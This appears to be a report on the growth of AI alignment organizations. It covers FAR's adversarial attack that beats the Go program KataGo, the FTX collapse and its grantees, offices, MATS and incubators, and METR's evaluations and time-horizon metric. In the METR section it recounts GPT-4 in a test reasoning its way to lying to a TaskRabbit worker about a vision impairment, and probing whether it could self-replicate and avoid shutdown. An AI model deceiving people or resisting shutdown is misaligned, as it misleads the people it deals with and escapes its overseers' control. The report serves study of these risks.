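Three of the seven were companies, which was new for a field that had relied on charities and universities. Their founders hoped that customers or investors would pay for work that only a few donors had supported. This business model protected the companies from the loss of any one donor but gave them a reason to choose research they could sell.

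### FAR's attack on a Go program

FAR took part in one of the best-known experiments of the year, which showed that a much worse player could beat a program far better than any human at the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board wins. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016 (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*). Later programs became stronger still.

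In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win, and a search then examines possible continuations before the program chooses a move. Researchers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it considers. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and one might expect a program trained this way to find and fix its own weaknesses.

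The researchers, from FAR, MIT, Berkeley and McGill University, trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it:

1. The adversary started with random weights and played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, since its purpose was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. When planning, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but the attack did not use its weights.
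3. A beginner loses every game to KataGo and so learns little about how to win. The adversary therefore faced early, weak versions of KataGo first. When it won often enough, the researchers gave it a stronger version, and later one that searched more.

The first adversary took 0.13% as much computing to train as KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Many players would call this winning on a technicality. The researchers blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

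They trained another adversary against the patched program, this time with about 14% of KataGo's training computation. It found a real weakness, which it exploits by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. For most of the game, KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence, often until one move before it loses the whole ring.

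The table shows how often this adversary beat KataGo without the patch. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helped, but 10 million visits took over an hour per move even on an expensive home computer. The last row is based on only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. The attack had also improved since the January 2023 version by Wang and colleagues, which won just over 77% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength.

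The adversary that beat KataGo was not good at Go. Human amateurs beat it easily, though KataGo would beat those amateurs every time. This is strange because a player who beats experts normally beats beginners too.

People could reproduce the attack because it relied on a general plan rather than a precise sequence of moves. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied records of the games and learned to do it without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players then used ring attacks against several other leading Go programs.

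### Repairing KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developer added such rings to the starting positions of a small share of its training games. Soon afterwards, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that used 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against a repaired version, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

The researchers wanted to know whether their first result was a one-off or a sign of a fundamental weakness in KataGo and other very capable AI systems, Scientific American reported. A later study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024), tested three defenses. The first was more of the same training, in newer versions of KataGo. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to resist it. The third was a Go program built with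 a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's usual design was to blame.

| Defense | New attack | Search by the defended program | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones | 512 visits | 91% |
| The same | A ring attack | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| The same, to May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 visits | 56% |
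| Nine rounds of attack and defense | The ninth attacker | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| The same | A separately trained attacker | 512 visits | 81% |
| The same | The same attacker | 4,096 visits | 4% |
| Vision transformer | A ring attack | 65,536 visits | 78% |

Training against attacks largely protected KataGo from the ones it had trained on and made new ones harder to find. The vision transformer, which had no such training, lost 2.5% of its games at 512 visits even to the original adversary. The 4% in the table is a real improvement, but none of the defenses matched a human's resistance to ring attacks, which a novice can learn to avoid from a short explanation. Because the vision transformer also failed, the usual network design was unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play, because a program that only plays itself may never encounter the positions it misunderstands.

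They still thought that training against a large enough variety of attacks might work. Learning to resist attacks took little computation, but finding them took 18 times as much in the nine-round experiment.

### Why an alignment group chose a game

In 2022 language models still did worse than people at many tasks, so when one failed, nobody could tell whether a more capable model would have done better. Redwood had met this problem with its injury classifier. KataGo was good enough at Go that its failures could not be explained by a lack of general skill. Go also gives the defender an unusual advantage, because an opponent can only place a stone or pass, and every opponent is trying to win. A defeat is easy to recognize, and anyone can replay the game to see what went wrong.

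The experiment is good evidence that high average ability alone does not remove serious blind spots. It is less direct evidence about alignment, because KataGo's goal was the one its designer intended, to win. The connection is clearer when one AI supervises another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, a program can learn to exploit the mistakes of the network that scores it. A very capable supervisor might still have a weakness like KataGo's, and training would push the other program to find it.

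Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Their attacker could also practice indefinitely against a program that never changed. An AI company could watch for suspicious behavior and update its model during an attack, although an attacker can practice privately if the model's weights are public. The later study found, however, that even repeated updates did not protect KataGo from a new attacker.

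### The collapse

Wang and colleagues released the first version of their paper in November 2022, the month FTX failed. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them because much of the money had gone to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

The Future Fund's team had resigned the day before the filing, according to Fortune (2022). In their letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honor many of its commitments. They also had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had funded it. They gave grantees an email address and offered to answer questions in a personal capacity.

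Some people had distrusted Bankman-Fried for years. In a comment under the letter, a member of Lightcone, the organization that runs LessWrong, wrote that almost everyone they had asked about him had warned that he lied much more than most people. None of them had expected fraud on such a scale. Lightcone took the fund's money anyway, partly because doing so left more of other donors' money for better uses. The fund's leaders and larger recipients had more opportunity to ask questions than a student with a $5,000 grant, who could hardly have investigated a cryptocurrency exchange.

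The fund had also given large sums to organizations close to its staff. Fortune (2022) listed $15 million for Longview, a grantmaker that named Beckstead and MacAskill as advisors. Checking regrants for conflicts of interest offered little protection, since most of the fund's money went to projects its staff chose.

Grantees who had already received money faced legal and moral questions about keeping it. A bankruptcy court can reclaim some payments that a company made before it failed, and payments from the last three months were the most exposed. ARC, which had received $1.25 million, wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, even if the law did not require ARC to return it. ARC set aside the full amount, and by 2024 it had returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate, minus legal and administrative costs.

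ARC called its own decision straightforward because it had spent little of the grant and other donors were willing to replace the money. It thought the decision was harder for groups that had spent their grants on projects they would not otherwise have started. Some people argued that grantees who had done the work had earned their pay and should keep it. This argument is reasonable for someone who had given up a salary to do research, but it does not justify keeping unspent money.

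Other funders stepped in cautiously. Nonlinear, a small nonprofit, offered emergency grants of up to about $10,000 to people who had been counting on the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for help, but paused most new commitments in this area while it worked out how much more it would have to cover.

### Who lost, and whether the foundings stopped

None of the seven organizations closed immediately. The Center for AI Safety received about $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in November 2022 and another $4 million the following April. FAR continued to grow and later gave grants to other researchers with $12 million from Open Philanthropy, according to its *Grant Program* page. Lightcone closed its shared offices in Berkeley in March 2023, though lost funding was only one of its reasons. Ought turned Elicit into a company that year, but Ought had been moving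 toward a commercial product since before the Future Fund existed.

People on small individual grants probably had the least protection. An established organization could show another donor its staff and earlier results, but someone who had just left a job to learn about alignment often had only a promise from a regrantor. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported many such people, estimated that it was short about $450,000 a month.

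New organizations still kept appearing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, opened in spring 2023. Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training, followed in the autumn, and ARC's evaluation team became an independent organization, METR, before the end of the year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund alone gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023, more than in its first four years combined.

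These dates are strong evidence that people kept founding alignment organizations after the collapse, but much weaker evidence that the collapse did no harm. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, and the sudden public interest in AI brought new people and donors to the subject just as FTX's money disappeared. Far fewer organizations might have been founded in 2023 without ChatGPT, and more might have been founded if the Future Fund had stayed open, particularly by people unknown to established donors.

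## Shared offices, training programs and incubators

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, has said that the organization, founded in 2023, "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS," a training program. MATS quoted him in its call for applications for summer 2026, which also names five other organizations that former participants co-founded. By then a newcomer could train at MATS, share an office with other safety researchers, operate under a charity's legal status and join an incubator, a program that helps founders start organizations. Most of these arrangements date from after 2020.

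### From a project to an organization

A new research group often takes most of the following steps:

1. **A project with a mentor.** One of the founders of Timaeus told MATS that the organization grew out of a research agenda. Something like that agenda would probably have appeared anyway, the founder thought, but more than a year later.
2. **A few collaborators.** Live Theory, a London group that studies new research methods for AI safety, had about four people putting much of their time into it before it could pay them.
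3. **Desks.** Apollo Research and Leap Labs worked from a shared office in London while they were still small.
4. **A legal home.** Diogo Cruz started Anchor Research, which tests AI agents that run for days or weeks, under an existing American charity.
5. **A first small grant.** Luthien, a Seattle nonprofit that builds tools for controlling untrustworthy AI, wanted $500,000 and began with a seed grant that covered part of it.
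6. **Independence.** The Safe AI Forum left the charity that had housed it in 2025.

Some founders skip steps or take them in a different order. Jonathan Happel worked full time for several months on TamperSec, which makes tamper-proof boxes for AI hardware, before joining an incubator.

The fourth step usually means fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity runs a new project under its own legal status until the project can operate independently. The charity receives donations for the project, spends them on it, employs the project's staff and signs its contracts. The founders can start work without first setting up their own charity, but the sponsor is legally responsible for the project and has the final say over its money.

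FAR.AI, the research nonprofit, sponsored the Safe AI Forum from 2023. The forum brings scientists from different countries together to discuss extreme risks from AI. It is not an alignment research organization, but research groups use the same kind of sponsorship. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) explains that both sides always meant the sponsorship to be temporary. After the forum obtained its own tax-exempt status, the two teams moved its activities to the new organization, finishing by May 2025. FAR's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined the forum's board in a personal capacity, which gave the forum continuity but also left him with some influence over it.

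### Four offices

Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, opened an office in Berkeley in August 2021. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace of Lightcone estimated in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that 500 to 600 people used the office before it closed in March 2023. About 100 of them could come more or less whenever they liked. Lightcone admitted people whose work on existential risk its team respected, and people in good standing among effective altruists, such as those with major grants from Open Philanthropy or FTX. Three organizations had their main office there: AI Impacts, FAR and Encultured AI. The last two were founded in 2022, so they spent their first year in the building.

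Lightcone spent $70,000 a month on rent, $35,000 on food and drink and $5,000 on contractors, plus about $75,000 a year in staff time. The total was about $1.4 million a year, or $14,000 for each regular user. The rent was about 1.5 times what it needed to be, because Lightcone had rented from WeWork so that it could open within three weeks, and then put off signing a long lease. The true cost may have been higher, as a commenter in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* gives $3 million for operating the offices. Lightcone replied there that most of its money had come from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with a large contribution from the FTX Future Fund in 2022.

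Constellation, a larger Berkeley office that began as a project of Redwood Research, was open by October 2022. According to the anonymous *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, it covered about 30,000 square feet, and its users included staff from Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and ARC. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space* (2023) describes a $3 million grant for the space, which people from about 20 organizations were using. According to Good Ventures' *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses* (2024), Constellation received another $16.75 million a year later, which also paid for research, workshops and fellowships. Constellation has since become a separate nonprofit.

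FAR opened its own Berkeley office, FAR Labs, in March 2023, the month the Lightcone offices closed. Most of the first 30 members came from four organizations, according to *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*. FAR Labs charged members enough to break even or run at a small loss. Open Philanthropy gave FAR $280,000 for the office and later, according to Good Ventures, $1.7 million over three years.

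The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened in September 2023. Its founders included the two directors of MATS, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith. It housed Apollo, Leap Labs and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, and hosted London sessions of several training programs. LISA said it would mostly admit people with a record of good safety research or a convincing reference. Its directors decided on applications with an advisory board of people from the resident organizations. Short-term visitors paid nothing, and long-term residents paid according to their means.

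In a funding request, LISA estimated that a basic office for 120 researchers would cost $1.22 million a year, or about $10,000 each. Providing free or cheap desks for people who could not pay would raise the total to $2.28 million, and adding ten research fellows would raise it to $3.74 million. Each fellow would cost about $100,000, so desk space is a small part of the cost of supporting a researcher. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — London Coworking Space* describes one of several grants to LISA, for £640,000 over two years. A larger grant of £1,268,000 followed in March 2025.

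| Office | Dates | Size | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone offices, Berkeley | August 2021 – March 2023 | About 100 regular users | About $1.4 million a year, possibly more |
| Constellation, Berkeley | By October 2022 – present | About 20 organizations in 2023; over 200 people a week in 2026 | No separate figure for the office |
| FAR Labs, Berkeley | March 2023 – present | About 40 members in December 2023 | Run at cost or a slight loss |
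| LISA, London | September 2023 – present | Planned for 120 researchers | $1.22 million to $3.74 million a year |

Open Philanthropy helped pay for all four, and some of its staff worked at Constellation. A founder with a desk could therefore meet the people most likely to fund the work. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd describes Constellation, LISA and FAR Labs as places that grantmakers frequent. He thinks he would have struggled to make the connections that helped MATS grow if he had not attended a Lightcone workshop in the winter of 2021–22. This is a good argument for giving outsiders desks, but it also means that founders who cannot get into one of these offices have a disadvantage unrelated to the quality of their research.

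### MATS and other training programs

MATS ran its first program in the winter of 2021–22 and had trained 446 people by the end of 2025. In summer 2026 it offered 12 weeks with a mentor, housing, meals, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing. About three-quarters of participants continue for another 6 to 12 months with full funding. This extension is probably more useful to would-be founders than the first 12 weeks, because it funds them while they have an idea but no organization to employ them.

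MATS reported that about 10% of its former participants have co-founded AI safety startups. That would be around 45 people but fewer organizations, because some of them founded one together. The examples MATS gives are Apollo, Timaeus, Leap Labs, Simplex, Theorem and Workshop Labs.

Other programs mostly feed into MATS. ARENA, which runs at LISA, is a four- to five-week course in machine learning engineering for people who want to work on AI safety. One former MATS participant regretted attending MATS before learning those skills at ARENA. AI Safety Camp organizes newcomers into research teams, and another MATS participant went on to an interpretability project there. Both programs can give people skills and collaborators, but there is much less evidence that they have produced founders.

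### What the outcome figures can show

In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programs and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (methods for using AI safely even if it is misaligned), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. The share among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the people who did not reply worked on alignment, to about 90%, if all of them did.

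The survey also asked what difference MATS had made. Founders of four organizations gave quite different answers:

| Organization | The founder's view of MATS's effect |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | It would not exist without MATS |
| Cadenza Labs | Probably no version of it would have existed |
| PRISM Eval | Started more than six months sooner and much better; possibly would not have existed |
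| Timaeus | Very hard to say; the agenda probably came more than a year sooner |

These answers are useful because the founders know their own plans best, but they cannot know what they would have done if they had been rejected. Hobbhahn might have met other collaborators or started Apollo a year later under another name. Founders also have reasons to give generous credit to a program that helped them.

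MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to Kidd's replies under *AI safety undervalues founders*. A program that selects so strictly will have successful graduates even if it teaches them nothing, so a comparison group would help in judging its effect. MATS could track the applicants it narrowly rejected and see how many found safety jobs or started organizations. Kidd has argued that the right comparison is with junior researchers who get a grant, move to a research hub and hope to find a mentor there. The rejected applicants' outcomes would show how often that works.

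Smaller groups of participants had more mixed results. MATS reported that five months after one extension in 2024, 61% of participants were working full time on AI safety, but only 6% had jobs at technical safety organizations, and 17% had found no work. A third were doing independent research. These figures support LISA's argument that training programs were producing researchers faster than existing organizations could hire them. They also suggest that some people may start organizations because nobody will employ them, so the founding of an organization is not in itself a sign that the field needs it.

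A later MATS survey received 123 replies. According to an unsigned analysis, the results are best read as an upper limit on the program's effect, because engaged and successful alumni are more likely to answer.

### Incubators

Catalyze Impact ran its first incubation program in London in the winter of 2024–25, using LISA's offices. Catalyze Impact introduced 11 organizations that took part. Seven planned to do technical safety research or build tools for it:

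- **Wiser Human** tests whether AI systems can get around the safeguards meant to control them.
- **Luthien** develops control systems that companies could use in practice.
- **Anchor Research** studies whether AI agents drift away from their goals over long periods.
- **Lyra Research** uses AI agents to automate safety research.
- **A company without a public name**, founded by Jacques Thibodeau, also works on automating safety research.
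- **Live Theory** wants to use AI to adapt theories and research papers to different situations.
- **Aintelope** simulates brain-like mechanisms to see whether they produce cooperative behavior.

The other four were TamperSec; Netholabs, which records mouse brains to simulate brains on computers; More Light, which protects whistleblowers at AI companies; and AI Leadership Collective, which trains company employees to start safety projects. All four may reduce risk, but they are not alignment research organizations as this report defines the term.

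Most of the founders wanted modest sums. Lyra asked for $100,000 to work quickly for six months, Anchor for $50,000 to $200,000, and Wiser Human for $400,000. TamperSec, which has to manufacture a product, could use up to $2 million. At least seven of the 11 organizations listed only one founder, although LISA says finding co-founders is one of the main difficulties that shared offices and programs should solve.

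The number 11 is a poor measure of how many organizations the incubator created. Catalyze Impact, Impact Academy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the investor Entrepreneur First all supported TamperSec, and each could reasonably list it as a success. Adding up several programs' figures would therefore count some organizations more than once. Catalyze Impact introduced its cohort soon after the program, when it was too early to tell which groups would still exist in two years, let alone which would produce good research.

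Seldon Lab, a San Francisco accelerator founded in early 2025, invests in safety startups and publishes research. According to Longterm Wiki, Seldon's companies have raised more than $10 million and sold products to major AI companies. This is evidence of commercial promise, but customers may be as willing to pay for ordinary security as for alignment work.

Constellation also hosts founders through a residency. The next one, starting in January 2027, offers three to six teams six months in Berkeley with desks, help with hiring and introductions to funders. Constellation charges nothing and takes no shares. Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues (2026) thought a lack of organizations was holding the field back, so they announced a list of incubators, investors and fiscal sponsors in *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*.

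Kidd agrees. He wrote that applications to participate in MATS were growing 1.8-fold a year, but the number of researchers working in the field only 1.25-fold. He acknowledged that he runs a program that trains founders, which gives him an interest in the conclusion. Several readers of *AI safety undervalues founders* objected. One struggled to think of a successful safety organization without at least one very experienced co-founder, and another asked whether Apollo had started with one. A third feared that incubators would lead people to start a fifth evaluation company or a fourth interpretability group instead of finding a neglected problem. That seems a real danger, since a founder who must describe an idea to investors in one page has good reason to choose one the investors already understand.

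### Why Lightcone closed its offices

Habryka and Pace had more serious objections to the offices. Habryka's main reason for closing them was that he no longer trusted the community they served. The offices helped everyone in that community do more, which was valuable only if most of what they did was good. He had begun to doubt this even before FTX collapsed. He thought alignment researchers had helped create the leading AI companies and had probably sped up a race between them through their work on human feedback. He also thought many people doing alignment research were mainly trying to make the subject look respectable.

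Habryka also worried that the offices themselves had strengthened a social hierarchy in which people feared being left out. He had given in to pressure to exclude interesting but awkward people. Some researchers told him they thought more clearly after leaving Berkeley. He admitted that part of his unhappiness might be the alienation people feel when a familiar community becomes more professional.

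Pace's reasons were more practical. He found an office difficult to experiment with, because the people running it had promised to provide a basic service and otherwise leave everyone alone. Admissions had come to depend heavily on people's standing among effective altruists, including many whose work he did not admire. He also saw few new projects come from collaborations in the building, except between people who already knew each other well. This last observation suggests that the offices were better at housing existing groups than at helping new ones form.

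One MATS participant who used the offices commented under *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that access to other alignment researchers had more than tripled their own rate of learning. Pace interviewed the leaders of the three resident organizations and 13 other people, and said he had discovered several benefits he had not known about. Another reader understood that the organizations in the building had, within weeks, raised money from the same donors for a new office. If so, Lightcone stopped supporting work it doubted, but closing the offices did little to slow that work.

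Lightcone continued to provide shared space, converting a run-down Berkeley hotel into Lighthaven. The venue mostly hosts conferences and programs and has only 10 to 20 permanent residents. Lightcone charges for most of what it offers there. Habryka thought charging made people less inclined to flatter their hosts, since paying customers did not have to stay in Lightcone's favor.

### Shared opinions, two cities and the companies

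Habryka's complaint about pressure to hold the right views applies to the other hubs. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that when funders and researchers live and work in a few buildings, they may mistake groupthink for truth. For example, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety attributed the popularity of one kind of interpretability research to the opinions of grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders.

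LISA planned to guard against this by supporting many different research agendas and bringing in outside speakers. Its admissions process may work against that aim, because leaders of the groups already in the building help choose newcomers. The other defense of relying on personal connections is that it makes selection faster. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to consider someone he already knew than a stranger from the internet. This is true, but choosing people this way also keeps the circle small.

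The hubs are concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Constellation defends this concentration by comparing it to Silicon Valley, where engineers, investors and companies attracted one another and each new company made the area more useful to the next. But startups have customers, so one whose neighbors all share the same mistaken idea will eventually find that nobody buys its product. A reader of Kidd's essay pointed out that alignment nonprofits get most of their feedback from funders, AI companies and the local opinion of what is prestigious, so a shared mistake can last much longer. Adding a hub in London made the field less concentrated. LISA's founders had a more modest argument for it, that many capable people could not move to California because of visas, partners or family.

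LISA also chose London because the major AI companies had offices there. Constellation has even closer ties to the companies. It helps run fellowships for Anthropic and OpenAI, and company staff work there alongside people from nonprofits. Constellation says, plausibly, that some research papers exist only because their authors met there. Independent researchers also need to know what the companies are doing, but contact with company staff makes them easier to recruit. LISA lists hires by Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its achievements. That is reasonable if its purpose is to get more people working on AI safety, but each hire leaves one fewer person to start or join an independent organization.

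## Evaluation and model-science groups after ChatGPT, 2023–2024

The best-known alignment organizations that opened in 2023 and 2024 studied models that AI companies had already trained. METR measured how much work the models could do without help. Apollo Research and Palisade Research looked for deception and resistance to control, Transluce built tools for examining models' behavior, and Timaeus tried to explain how training shapes models. In 2024, one of the field's two oldest institutes closed and the other largely gave up research.

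### Why outside testing was in demand

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million users within about two months. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and could write working programs and pass many professional exams. People could now reasonably ask whether a commercial product might help someone build a weapon, or act in ways its makers could not stop. The companies building these models knew the most about such risks, but they also had the strongest interest in saying the risks were low.

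In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that inside and outside experts would test their new models before release. In November the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and announced its AI Safety Institute. Companies also began publishing "responsible scaling policies" that committed them to stronger precautions once their models reached certain dangerous abilities. In September 2023 METR, still under its earlier name, described the basic parts of such a policy. These policies depend on tests, because companies need to know when their models have become dangerous enough to require the precautions.

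### From ARC Evals to METR

Beth Barnes, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, started a team called ARC Evals inside the Alignment Research Center in 2022. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the team tested whether the model could survive and spread without its makers' help. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests on early versions of its models since that launch.

According to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the team connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and hand work to copies of itself. They then tested whether it could make money, copy itself to new servers and protect itself from being shut down, starting with a little money and a cloud computing account. GPT-4 failed. The team had tested early versions without training them for the task, so the result was weaker evidence about the model OpenAI eventually sold.

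In a part of the test that became famous, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned that it should make up an excuse and replied that it had a vision impairment. The researchers had set up the task and carried out some of the steps for GPT-4, but newspapers reported the exchange as a machine tricking a person.

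ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, which had housed it while it was small, much as a fiscal sponsor would. On December 4 it became METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. METR has since grown far richer than ARC, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

### How the time horizon works

The GPT-4 test was limited as a warning system because a model's failure to copy itself did not show how close it was to succeeding. On ordinary benchmarks, new models soon get nearly everything right, and the scores stop being informative. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure that could cover both weak and strong models, called the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI completes half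 the time.

METR calculated it as follows:

1. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person a second or so, such as choosing which of four files is a program. The longest took many hours. One eight-hour task was to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.
2. They paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. More than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person took one hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate.
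3. Each AI attempted each task about eight times. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if it reached a score that represented human performance.
4. For each AI, they fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of task length, and read off the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve has the formula:

**P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log h − log t)))**

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and the formula gives 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two matters as much as going from ten hours to twenty.

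OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The table shows the formula's predictions for a model with that horizon, using base-2 logarithms and an illustrative β of 0.6.

| Length of task for a person | log₂ h − log₂ t | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 22 minutes | 2.32 | 80% |
| 55 minutes | 1 | 65% |
| 110 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 220 minutes | −1 | 35% |
| 440 minutes | −2 | 23% |

Kwa and colleagues compared 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. GPT-2, the oldest, had a horizon of two seconds. A line fitted through all the models showed the horizon doubling about every seven months (207 days, 95% confidence interval 166 to 240). The researchers were more confident in this rate than in any one model's horizon, because a task suite that is too easy raises every model's estimate together.

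Extrapolating the trend gives a rough date for when an AI would complete half of all month-long tasks. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, which is 91 times o3's horizon. That requires about 6.5 doublings at 207 days each, or roughly 3.7 years, so o3's successors would reach it around the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues gave a later central estimate of mid-2029, because o3 was somewhat ahead of the long-run trend. They also noted that progress seemed faster from 2024, in which case the date could be 2027 or even late 2026.

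### What the number leaves out

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current results and answers to common questions, explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of a task. Many people took it to mean how long an AI can work by itself, but an agent usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

The measure also depends on whose completion times are used. When Kwa and colleagues tried real software problems from METR's own work, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take an insider 7 to 24 minutes. The AI performed as expected from the contractors' times. METR accepts the point and advises readers to compare the AI with a new hire or a freelancer, who also knows little about the project.

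A more serious objection is that most tasks in the suite have clear instructions and answers a computer can check, while real work often has neither. To study this, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as surroundings that change while the agent works. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. This is a good reply to the claim that progress on messy work would stall, but it is less convincing for work much messier than anything in the suite. METR also later found that agents succeed substantially less often when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it.

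METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other domains, including self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface. METR found similar exponential trends across domains, but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so a single figure for "AI" would be misleading.

Success half the time is also a low standard. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks models complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter, though their length doubled about as fast. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. If so, a model with a two-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of under two minutes. METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure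 such high reliability. Its data suggest that a constant chance of failure cannot be the whole explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which tasks the model always completes can rely on it for those tasks more than its horizon suggests.

Statisticians have questioned the curve itself. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, and that the assumption roughly holds outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed this range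 between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain some of their rapid progress in those years but cannot explain progress since then.

### The 2026 figures

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised suite of 228 tasks (METR, 2026). The first five rows of the table come from it.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
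| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | |

On the new suite, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 on the old one. Since 2024 it had doubled every 89 days. Part of the change came from the tasks, because the revised suite lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thought the new suite was better but acknowledged that it measured something slightly different.

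METR was also running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Paying several experts to spend a week each on one task is expensive, and some of the experts will fail. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes estimating human times from the pattern of models' successes and failures, which would avoid new human trials but still rely on earlier ones to calibrate the estimates. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

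Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes an earlier guess that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. By February of that year, Opus 4.6 was already halfway to 24 hours. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons had recently grown tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending much of their computing budget on reinforcement learning.

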